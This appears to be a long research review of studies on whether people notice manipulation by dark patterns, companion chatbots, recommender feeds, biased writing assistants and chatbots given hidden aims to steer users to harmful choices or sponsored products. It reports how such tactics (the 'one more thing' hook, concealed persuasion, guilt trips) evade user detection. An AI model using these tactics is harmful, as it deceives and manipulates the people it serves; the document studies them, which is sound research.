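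The experiment also ended too early to record delayed complaints. A real customer who accepted such a plan would eventually see a charge on their bank statement, and some of the people who seemed content might then have become furious. Someone whose opinions have shifted during conversations with a chatbot gets no similar reminder to ask how it happened.

The people who give in may also differ from those who resist. In the control group, education had no significant relationship with accepting the plan. In the mild group, less educated people were more likely to accept, even after the researchers accounted for income and other characteristics. In the aggressive group, this relationship disappeared once they accounted for income. If complaints come mainly from people who resist, they will under-represent the less educated people whom the mild design was more likely to influence.

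### Dark patterns that improve people's mood

The first experiment combined several tactics, so it couldn't show which ones annoyed people. Strahilevitz's presentation describes a second experiment, with 3,777 participants, that did more to separate them. Each person saw an offer for a similar plan with between zero and three dark patterns. This time the free trial lasted one month, and the plan then cost either $8.99 or $38.99 a month.

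Two of the tactics left people in a significantly better mood than the control version did. The hidden information version advertised a free month and put the later price in small grey print at the bottom of the page. The false scarcity version congratulated people on being selected and warned them that only three trial memberships were left. Mood did not differ significantly from the control when a version shamed people for declining, told them how many others had accepted, preselected "Accept", recommended accepting, or made them click through extra screens to decline.

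The result for hidden information makes sense, because an offer looks better when people don't see the price. But this means user satisfaction can rise when a design gets worse. A company that compared the two versions on mood alone would conclude that hiding the price had improved its product.

Half of the participants also got a trick question, "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" Answering yes meant accepting the plan, and 33.4% did so. Only half of them later told the researchers that they had accepted. The other half, about one in six of everyone who saw the question, had signed up without realising it and so could hardly complain about it.

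People who spent longer on the trick question were less interested in taking part in further research. They may have worked out what it meant and resented it, or they may just have found the question tiring.

Participants may also have minded less because they expected to be able to undo their choice. Someone who is sure they will cancel has little reason to object to the price or to how the company got them to sign up. In the survey, 73.7% said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel at the end of the free month, though Strahilevitz thinks substantially fewer would. The monthly price had no significant effect on acceptance, which was 19.8% at $8.99 and 17.3% at $38.99.

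### When the chatbot doesn't want you to go

Chatbots can also apply pressure in conversation. De Freitas and colleagues first checked how often companion apps do this when a user tries to leave. They held short conversations with six apps, said goodbye, and collected 200 replies from each. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

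The researchers' farewell experiment had 1,161 participants and tested five manipulative replies, including the plea and the hook. In the control group, the chatbot said goodbye and wished the person a calm and peaceful day. Participants could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes.

To measure the backlash, the researchers showed a single exchange to 1,137 other people and asked them to imagine using the app. These people rated how likely they would be to stop using it and to warn others about it. The table combines the two experiments.

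| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Further messages sent | Intent to quit (out of 100) | Intent to warn others (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Demands an answer before the user leaves | 1.46 | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 70.0 | 62.1 |
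| Grabs the user by the arm and says "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 73.8 | 67.3 |

The hook, "one more thing", was by far the most effective reply, and it didn't significantly raise either kind of backlash. The coercive reply in the last row kept people chatting for less than half as many messages as the hook did, and it made them far more likely to say they would quit or warn others. The plea caused almost as much backlash as the coercive reply and was the least effective of the five. We can therefore tell very little about how well a reply worked from how much it annoyed people.

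In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't require a strong relationship with the chatbot. The researchers attribute its effect to curiosity, since people who felt more curious stayed longer and enjoyment didn't explain the difference.

The chat transcripts also show that people can object without sounding annoyed. The researchers coded 250 conversations in which the person sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, but only 14.8% contained a negative reaction, while 42.8% contained a polite one. Even when the chatbot wrote that it was grabbing them by the arm, 43.5% of people were polite. One person who was trying to leave suggested talking again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Software that looks for angry messages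 would miss this person.

The backlash ratings are more useful for ranking the replies than for predicting how many people would complain. People judged one exchange in an app they had never used, and saying you would warn others takes much less effort than doing it.

A handful of real complaints provide a little evidence that fits the ratings. One participant in the chat experiment posted a screenshot on Reddit, and others joined in. The quoted comments describe the chatbot as "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive", and one person wrote that it had given them "the ICK". These words fit the plea and the coercive reply much better than they fit the hook.

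### Recognising manipulation without objecting to it

The people who read the exchanges rated all five replies, including the hook, as significantly more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. On average, they recognised that something was off about the hook but didn't report a greater intention to quit or to warn anyone. In terms of the four steps, the signal was lost between noticing the influence and objecting to it.

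Still, in the researchers' statistical analysis, people who saw a reply as manipulative had a stronger intention to quit, and this was true for every reply, including the hook. Something else about the hook, plausibly its friendly tone, must have offset that intention.

The hook might also have looked worse if it had been compared with a kinder goodbye. In the backlash test, the researchers replaced the warm goodbye from the chat experiment with "Okay. That's all for now". Such a curt reply might put some people off a companion app, and it already scored 45.6 out of 100 for intent to quit.

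De Freitas has since said, in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), that people "are actually not very good at detecting that they're being manipulated" by the hook. This seems to conflict with the ratings, but both could be true. A higher average rating doesn't mean that most people saw the hook as manipulative. The raters also read a short exchange and answered a question about manipulation, which is easier than spotting the tactic while wondering what the chatbot is about to say.

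A later summary of the research, from April 2026, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive manipulative intent. De Freitas and colleagues call this a cognitive defence. It is good for users but may not help developers much, because someone who recognises the manipulation and closes the app leaves the same record as someone who has finished talking, unless they say why they left.

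All of these experiments tested people in a single session, so they can't show what happens when someone meets the same tactic every day. Repetition could make the tactic easier to recognise and more irritating, especially if the "one more thing" is never worth hearing. People could also get so used to the tactic that they stop noticing it.

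## Do people notice what recommender systems do to them?

People could see the dark patterns in those experiments, even if many overlooked them, but a recommender system's influence is often invisible. Most posts in a feed are ordinary, and the system influences users by choosing which ones to show. Facebook said in 2013 that an average of 1,500 items could appear in a user's News Feed at any one time, according to *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment* (Meyer, 2014). Users see the top-ranked items but never the feed that a different ranking would have given them.

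A user who suspected a slant would also have trouble confirming it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts in each of X's two feeds for hundreds of users. The chronological feed lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, while the algorithmic feed reorders them and adds posts from other accounts. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, a difference of two or three posts per hundred. Even if posts were independent, the count would vary by three or four from one batch of 100 to the next by chance. To be fairly sure of the difference, a user would have to classify about 1,700 posts from each feed.

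### What people know about their feeds

In the early 2010s, many people didn't know that their feed was ranked. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, and asked whether a friend's public post would appear in their News Feed. Twenty-five of the 40 believed that everything their friends posted appeared there. When these participants missed a post, they blamed themselves for scrolling too quickly or not visiting often enough.

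The researchers then showed participants everything their friends had posted, next to what Facebook had put in their feeds. Some realised that they had been drawing conclusions about their friends from the ranking. Seven had assumed that friends who were missing from the feed didn't post. Others had thought a friend chose not to share things with them because they weren't close.

These people noticed an effect of the ranking, and some probably minded it, but they blamed a friend for going quiet, so they had no reason to complain to Facebook. The four steps from noticing to tracing leave out this way of losing the signal.

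Nineteen participants were dissatisfied or angry when they saw the missing posts, including some who already knew about the filtering. For most of them the anger didn't last. More than half of the participants came to appreciate the filtering, because much of what Facebook hid didn't interest them. When given a sample of posts to rearrange, participants moved an average of only 17% between "shown" and "hidden". Two to six months later, 24 of the 30 people who replied to a follow-up were at least as satisfied with News Feed as before. One had stopped using Facebook and wrote, "I felt like I was being lied to".

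So most of these users accepted the filtering once somebody explained it, which suggests it was mostly not unwanted in the sense used here. But they were judging which posts Facebook had hidden. The researchers' tool couldn't show them whether the ranking had changed their mood or opinions, and they might have felt differently about that.

The 15 people who already knew about the filtering had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve had compared how often different friends appeared. All seven who managed a Facebook page or group knew, and they said Facebook's figures on how many people each post reached had made them suspicious. People who had used Facebook for more years were not noticeably more likely to know. People seem to discover a ranking by making comparisons, and most feeds give them little to compare. ChatGPT users made a similar comparison when a new model suddenly replaced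 the one they knew.

More people probably know about ranking now, because some platforms make it visible. By 2023 X had separate tabs for its algorithmic and chronological feeds, and 24% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study were using the chronological one. Those users had actively chosen it, since the algorithmic feed was the default. But someone can know that an algorithm picks their posts without knowing which way it skews their feed.

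### The emotion experiment

In January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for one week, without telling them, to test whether its ranking could affect their emotions. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that Facebook left out some posts containing positive words for one group and some containing negative words for another. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out of a given viewing, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

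The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. People also wrote about 3% less when Facebook hid positive posts, so the usage data did show a small reaction.

No one is known to have complained about the experiment in the 29 months before the paper came out. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, note that users didn't know about it until the media reported it, and that even then they couldn't find out whether Facebook had altered their own feeds. Some users may have found Facebook a bit gloomy that week, but they would have had no reason to blame the ranking.

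Even publication didn't cause an immediate outcry. The paper appeared online on 2 June 2014, and Cornell University, where two of its authors had worked on it, issued a press release on 10 June. In The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014), a list of sources on the controversy, nearly all the dated commentary is from 28 to 30 June.

Many people then reacted angrily. Hallinan and colleagues cite a poll of Guardian readers in which 84% said they had lost trust in Facebook and 66% were considering closing their accounts, though those who answered were presumably more upset than most people. One of the researchers received hundreds of emails from worried members of the public. A privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, and some European countries began investigating. But the Los Angeles Times (2014) reported that many users "responded with a shrug".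 In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

Critics disagreed about what had made people angry. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* describes the outrage as focused on the lack of consent and of meaningful outside review. *Untangling research and practice* argues that growing discomfort with "big data" fuelled the anger, and that the focus on consent and review missed the point. Hallinan and colleagues read 2,790 comments on 20 news articles and found support for both views. Some commenters objected to Facebook running any experiment on them, while others were alarmed at how much power it had over their feeds. Others couldn't see why anyone was surprised.

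The outcry is good evidence that many people would object to this kind of influence if they knew about it, but poor evidence of how strong the influence was. Adam Kramer, the paper's co-author at Facebook, said the effect was about the smallest the study could have detected. The public reaction would probably have been much the same if the effect had been ten times larger.

The complaints also depended entirely on Facebook's decision to publish. The company also changed its ranking routinely. In 2013, for example, it made News Feed show more news stories, and Meyer reports that sites such as BuzzFeed and Upworthy then had record numbers of visitors. Users can't read a scientific paper about most such changes. A company that wanted fewer complaints could conclude from the episode that it should publish less.

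### Feeds that change feelings

When asked about each post, people do object to some of what a ranking picks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter's main feed then used engagement-based ranking, which favours tweets a person is likely to respond to, for example by replying, sharing or lingering. The researchers collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts that person followed, mixed them, and asked the person about each one.

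Twitter's ranked feed contained angrier, more partisan tweets than the chronological feed, and its political tweets left readers feeling worse about the other side. Participants wanted those political tweets less than the ones in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations, though they very slightly preferred the ranked feed across tweets of all kinds. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. A developer who looked only at usage would therefore have thought users liked the ranking, even though they minded some of what it did.

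The study compared two feeds for the same person at one moment, so it can't show whether the ranking had a lasting effect on anyone's views. But it shows a problem with acting on what people object to. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets that participants said they wanted. It contained less hostility than the ranked feed, but almost all of the reduction was in hostility towards the reader's own side. People seem to mind insults much less when they are aimed at their opponents, so a developer who followed people's objections would leave those insults in place. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with more might do better.

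*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users in the United States in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, for a week. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

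| | Hostile posts pushed down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with control | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0 to 100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Said they noticed no effect on their experience: altered feed | 73.4% | 72.9% |
| Said they noticed no effect on their experience: control | 76.4% | 73.7% |

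The changes in warmth are small, but the researchers estimate that each equals about three years of the long-term change in how Americans feel about the other party. Participants hardly noticed anything. About three quarters said the extension hadn't affected their experience on X, and people with altered feeds were almost as likely to say so as those with unaltered feeds. The researchers also trained a program to predict from the written answers whether someone's feed had been altered, and it did no better than chance.

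The change didn't show up in usage either. People with altered feeds opened X about as often as the control groups and spent about as long there, with no significant difference in how often they liked or reposted posts.

Yet the extra posts did make people angrier, and they reported that anger when a question appeared in their feed. They didn't connect it with a change in the feed, and they presumably directed some of it at the politicians and strangers in the posts. The Facebook users who thought their friends had gone quiet made a similar mistake. A developer could collect many reports of displeasure from users of a feed like this and find that almost none mention the ranking.

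The result is a limited test of whether people notice. The question was about the extension, so someone who saw more hostility but attributed it to the election would have answered no. About 4% reported seeing more politics, and they were spread evenly across the groups. A week is also short, and people might notice a larger change or one that lasted for months.

### Feeds that change opinions

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They compared participants who had to switch feeds with those who had started on the same feed and stayed on it. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

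| | Switched to the algorithmic feed | Switched to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

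All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. Switching to the algorithmic feed made opinions more conservative, but switching away from it didn't shift them back. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

Participants knew which feed they were using, but the main results don't measure whether they noticed its slant. Their behaviour gave no warning of its influence. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed were less likely to cut down on X than those who stayed on the chronological one, and they were no less satisfied with their lives. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, some of whom may have welcomed the influence because they were glad to find accounts they agreed with.

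The second column matters because switching feeds is one of the few ways a user can object to a ranking. People who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed had begun following more conservative activists, and they would keep seeing those accounts after switching to the chronological feed. Their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Because they had chosen to follow these accounts, the slant would now look like their own taste.

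### When the ranking changes nothing

Some large experiments that changed users' feeds found no effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to replace some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. According to a summary by Gauthier and colleagues, the switch substantially changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Related experiments with reshared posts and content from like-minded sources on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes.

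If those rankings weren't changing anyone's politics, users had no such change to complain about, and their silence was accurate. But Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the Meta experiment may have missed an effect because it switched the ranking off. Switching the ranking off had no effect on X either, perhaps because people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. An experiment that switched Meta's ranking on might have found an effect.

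This explanation is plausible but not proven. Only about 1,200 of the X users started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may react to a ranking differently from people who never thought about it. The platforms also differ, and X's ranking in 2023 favoured one side. Given the Meta and X results, I would not assume that every ranked feed changes opinions, or that none does.

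The Meta users who were switched from the ranked feed to a chronological one also used the platforms less. A company that treats falling use as a sign of displeasure would conclude that they disliked the chronological feed, regardless of how either feed affected their opinions.

### Do the feedback buttons work?

Many platforms let users object to a particular item by pressing a button such as "Not interested" or "Dislike". Milli and colleagues say that platforms rarely observe preferences stated this way, so rankings still rely mainly on engagement.

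The Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's feedback buttons in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), with 22,722 volunteers who had installed its browser extension. When volunteers rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none for those in a control group. Mozilla then checked how often YouTube recommended similar videos. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" only 12%, and "Not interested" only 11%.

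In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Liu, Wu and Resnick found that one of the same buttons worked much better. They had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then tried to remove that topic from the accounts' recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page but had little effect on the recommendations next to a video.

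Both results could be right. The automated accounts only objected to a single topic, whereas Mozilla's volunteers were using YouTube normally and may have kept watching videos similar to those they had rejected. If the button works only for people who object as consistently as the automated accounts did, it won't help many people. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American YouTube users and found that 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed.

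Even a button that worked perfectly would let users reject only what they can see and dislike. They could reject a video, a channel or perhaps a topic, but not an increase of two or three conservative posts in every hundred.

### Flaws that take time to show

People might still complain later, once they find out that a recommendation was bad for them. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) examines mathematically how a platform could exploit that delay.

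In the model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products at a price. Each product is either good or bad, and the user learns which by using it. Good products never disappoint the user, but bad ones eventually do. Some bad products start out "glossy", meaning that something such as an attractive appearance or a delayed drawback hides the flaw for a while. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ. Once a bad product has no gloss, bad news about it arrives at a rate γ. If the user keeps using the product, an ordinary bad one therefore takes 1/γ on average to disappoint, and a glossy one takes 1/ρ + 1/γ.

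Suppose, with invented numbers, that bad news takes a month to arrive on average and gloss lasts a year. An ordinary bad product then disappoints after about one month and a glossy one after about 13. Suppose also that the user starts out thinking that half of all products are good and that half of the bad ones are glossy. After three months without a problem, a user who reasons correctly will be 69% sure that the product is good. If the product is glossy, a platform that can detect gloss knows that it is bad, because only bad products are glossy in this model.

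Before AI, the platform knows no more about gloss than the user does. With AI, it can estimate which products are glossy from the behaviour of similar customers. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this can help or harm the user:

- If gloss wears off quickly, the user benefits. The platform gains little from pushing glossy products, and its better information mostly helps it recommend good ones.
- If gloss lasts a long time, the user ends up worse off and the platform makes more money.
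- If gloss lasts and the platform has more products to offer, the user does worse still, because there are more glossy ones to choose from.

The model's harmful results depend on the assumption that users don't realise what the platform knows. Its users reason sensibly about their own experience but never ask why the platform is offering them this product at this price. Real people are sometimes more suspicious. In the model, a bad experience with one product also teaches users nothing about the others, whereas real customers may stop trusting the whole platform. Because the model is theoretical, it can't show how common long-lasting gloss is.

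If the model is roughly right, though, complaints come too late to protect the user. When bad news turns the user away from one product, the platform can offer another glossy one. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a platform could estimate short-term appeal from other customers' purchases, page visits and reviews. It could also use the complaints in those reviews to drop products that disappoint people, or to find the ones that take longest to disappoint them.

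## Do people notice when a chatbot or writing assistant shifts their views?

In most experiments, only a minority of people say that a writing assistant or chatbot was slanted, even though they can read every word that might be influencing them. People who already agree with it are the least likely to say so. A feed, by contrast, influences people partly through what it leaves out, so they have little to notice.

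### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear demonstration that a writing assistant can shift users' views on a public issue, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, much like email autocomplete. In one group, a hidden instruction made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and in another that it is bad.

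The assistant changed both what people wrote and what they said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without an assistant. On average, the favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the one critical of social media shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction.

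The researchers then asked people who had an assistant whether its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable" and whether it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument.

| | Assistant shared the person's view | Assistant opposed the person's view |
|---|---|---|
| Said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument | 34% | about 20% |

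People noticed the slant mostly when they disagreed with it, and even then more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Those who shared the assistant's view accepted more of its suggestions and were more willing to say it had influenced them, but they rarely thought it was slanted. People would normally have to notice both the slant and its effect on them to complain about steering, but those who noticed one tended not to notice the other.

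Steering is therefore hardest to notice when it agrees with what people already think. An assistant that pushed everyone slightly further the way they already leaned would probably get very few complaints, though it could turn many mild opinions into firm ones.

The figures for noticing are approximate. A single question covered both balance and reasonableness, so someone who saw the slant but found the arguments reasonable might well have answered yes. The researchers also asked people about their earlier opinions only after the task, so the group that "shared" the assistant's view may include some people it had just persuaded.

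### What irritated writers object to

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people do the same kind of task, then interviewed them while replaying their writing sessions. Most felt in control because they could always reject or edit a suggestion. One denied that the assistant had influenced them because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions." Another saw that they had moved away from their "original neutral stance" but was fine with it.

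These writers judged each suggestion separately, mostly by whether they agreed with it. One had planned to write about the positives of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". A series of statements can be one-sided even if the writer agrees with each one.

The assistant also influenced what people wrote about. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the earlier experiment and found that people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone. Some of the interviewees who disagreed with the assistant wrote counterarguments, so they still discussed the topic it had raised.

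Three of the 19 interviewees became persistently frustrated with the assistant. The first found its suggestions "rather annoying" for differing from their own opinion. The second, a trained writer, was angry that it jumped to examples too early, and the third thought its suggestions were unoriginal. If all three had complained to a developer, only the first complaint would have been about the slant, and the other two would have looked like requests for better writing.

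Other interviewees became less watchful. Two said they had read the suggestions in full at first, but came to trust the assistant and began accepting sentences without reading to the end. This happened within a single short essay, so people who use such a tool every day may check even less.

### Warnings that didn't help

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

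In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some used an autocomplete tool that favoured testing, and others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without the tool. On a five-point scale, people who used the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone.

The tool also had a stronger effect than the list, so the arguments can't fully explain the shift. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions. These users had good reason to believe they had resisted the tool, and probably wouldn't have complained that it had changed their minds.

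The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's views shifted. Those who used a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group didn't.

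Most people who saw the biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither disclosure reduced the shift in their views.

This resembles the experiments on defaults, in which people knew about an influence and still went along with it. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a conversation did help. Even a warning that fails to protect people might lead some of them to complain about the bias.

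### Chatbots with a hidden aim

Unlike a writing assistant, which only offers text, a chatbot can answer objections and adapt its arguments to the user. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again.

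One chatbot tried to help the user. A second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

| | Helpful chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option: financial decisions | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option: emotional decisions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
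| Found the chatbot helpful: financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the chatbot helpful: emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive: financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive: emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for financial decisions, but the gap is still large. It reports that 35.8% of participants switched to a harmful option after talking to the helpful chatbot, compared with 62.3% after talking to the one with only a hidden aim.

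Most people found the manipulative chatbots helpful. The researchers never asked them whether they thought the chatbot had a hidden motive, so more people may have been suspicious than said so. But ordinary feedback has much the same limitation, because developers learn of users' suspicions only when users mention them.

Giving the chatbot the list of tactics didn't lead more people to choose harmful options. In the financial decisions, about eleven people mentioned a hidden motive when the chatbot had the list, compared with about five when it didn't. Each group had only about 39 people, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a manipulative chatbot would do better without the list, because the tactics mainly made people more likely to notice a hidden motive.

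An early version of the chatbot in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, adapted from one in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, was so blatant that pilot participants often recognised its intent on their own. The researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. One pilot participant sensed that the chatbot was pushing them but couldn't tell how, and would have had trouble writing a useful complaint.

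In that experiment, the 250 people who talked to the subtler chatbot without disclosures moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief it was promoting. They rated its advice 4.30 out of 7 for bias, close to the middle of the scale, and mostly trusted its intentions. Some of the movement might have happened anyway, because the researchers chose topics on which people had given low initial ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. That can't explain most of it, because a second group, chosen in the same way but shown live disclosures, moved only 3.3 points.

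People are also slow to notice steering when they are choosing something they will actually receive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep or exchange for a dollar. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, while others talked to a chatbot instructed to promote them. In a third version, the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

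| | Search page | Persuasive chatbot | Persuasive chatbot that hid its aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a sponsored book | 22.4% | 61.2% | 40.7% |
| Reported any bias | about 12% | 22.3% | 14.6% |

The figure of about 12% for the search page follows from two others that Salvi and colleagues report. The people who suspected the page of bias were mostly guessing. When they named the books they thought it had promoted, they were right about as often as chance would predict. Some people will report bias after almost any shopping task, and the persuasive chatbot raised suspicion only about ten percentage points above that baseline. The chatbot that hid its aim raised it by about three.

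Hiding the chatbot's aim roughly halved its influence compared with the search page, but also removed about three quarters of the extra reports of bias. A company worried about complaints might accept that tradeoff. Shoppers who used a chatbot were also more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, so satisfaction scores would not have revealed the influence.

People who noticed the open persuasion usually knew what the chatbot was promoting, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Such reports may be rare, but developers should take them seriously.

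### Why a changed mind can feel unchanged

To report that a chatbot has changed their opinion, people have to compare what they think now with what they used to think, and they are not very good at this. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (2018), Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams asked people whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. In a later session, participants read a one-sided text, gave their current opinion and tried to recall their original one. Their recollections tended to be biased towards what they now believed.

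The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues contains a hint of the same problem. They assigned the assistants at random, so the groups should have had similar opinions of social media before the task. But the assistant shifted how people later recalled those earlier opinions by 14% of a standard deviation, and shifted their current opinions by about 20% of one. If the two measures are comparable, someone who compared their current opinion with the one they remembered would have found only about a third of the change.

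People can also give sincere reasons for a choice they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed this in a 2005 experiment on what they called choice blindness. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some explained their choice by praising features that only the rejected face had.

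Most people care much more about their view on the death penalty than about a face in a photograph, so they might be more likely to notice a change in that view. But the experiment shows why asking people for their reasons is a poor test of influence. Someone who picked up an opinion from an assistant may be able to defend it fluently and feel that they had always held it.

Writing with an assistant may make this more likely. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may infer their attitudes from what they have written, or adjust their attitudes to match it. Alternatively, the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. If either of the first two explanations is right, people's own essays persuade them, which would help explain why a warning about the assistant did so little.

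Gradual influence gives people no obvious moment to notice a change. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people whether groups of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average. After each judgement, participants saw the answer of an AI biased towards "sad". They called 49.9% of the groups sad before working with the AI. Once they were working with it, the share they called sad before seeing its answer rose to 50.7% in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. They had learned the AI's bias, and the researchers conclude that participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

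Asking people which source they found useful doesn't solve the problem either. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated Amazon products after reading the product description, and again after seeing an AI summary of the reviews and some of the reviews. They consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even though the summary had sometimes changed their ratings more. The summary had more influence when people saw it first, but it wasn't more influential overall, so their preference for the reviews was not simply a mistake.

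### How much do people really miss?

Some of these results are less alarming than they sound. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the favourable assistant raised the share of people who said social media was good for society by ten percentage points, which could happen if only one person in ten changed their answer. Between a fifth and a third of people said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, so many of those who denied it may have been right.

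The experiment can't show whether the people whose opinions shifted were the ones who reported a shift, because it has no reliable record of anyone's earlier opinion. Researchers would need to record opinions beforehand, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did in their second experiment, and compare how much each person's opinion shifted with what that person says about it.

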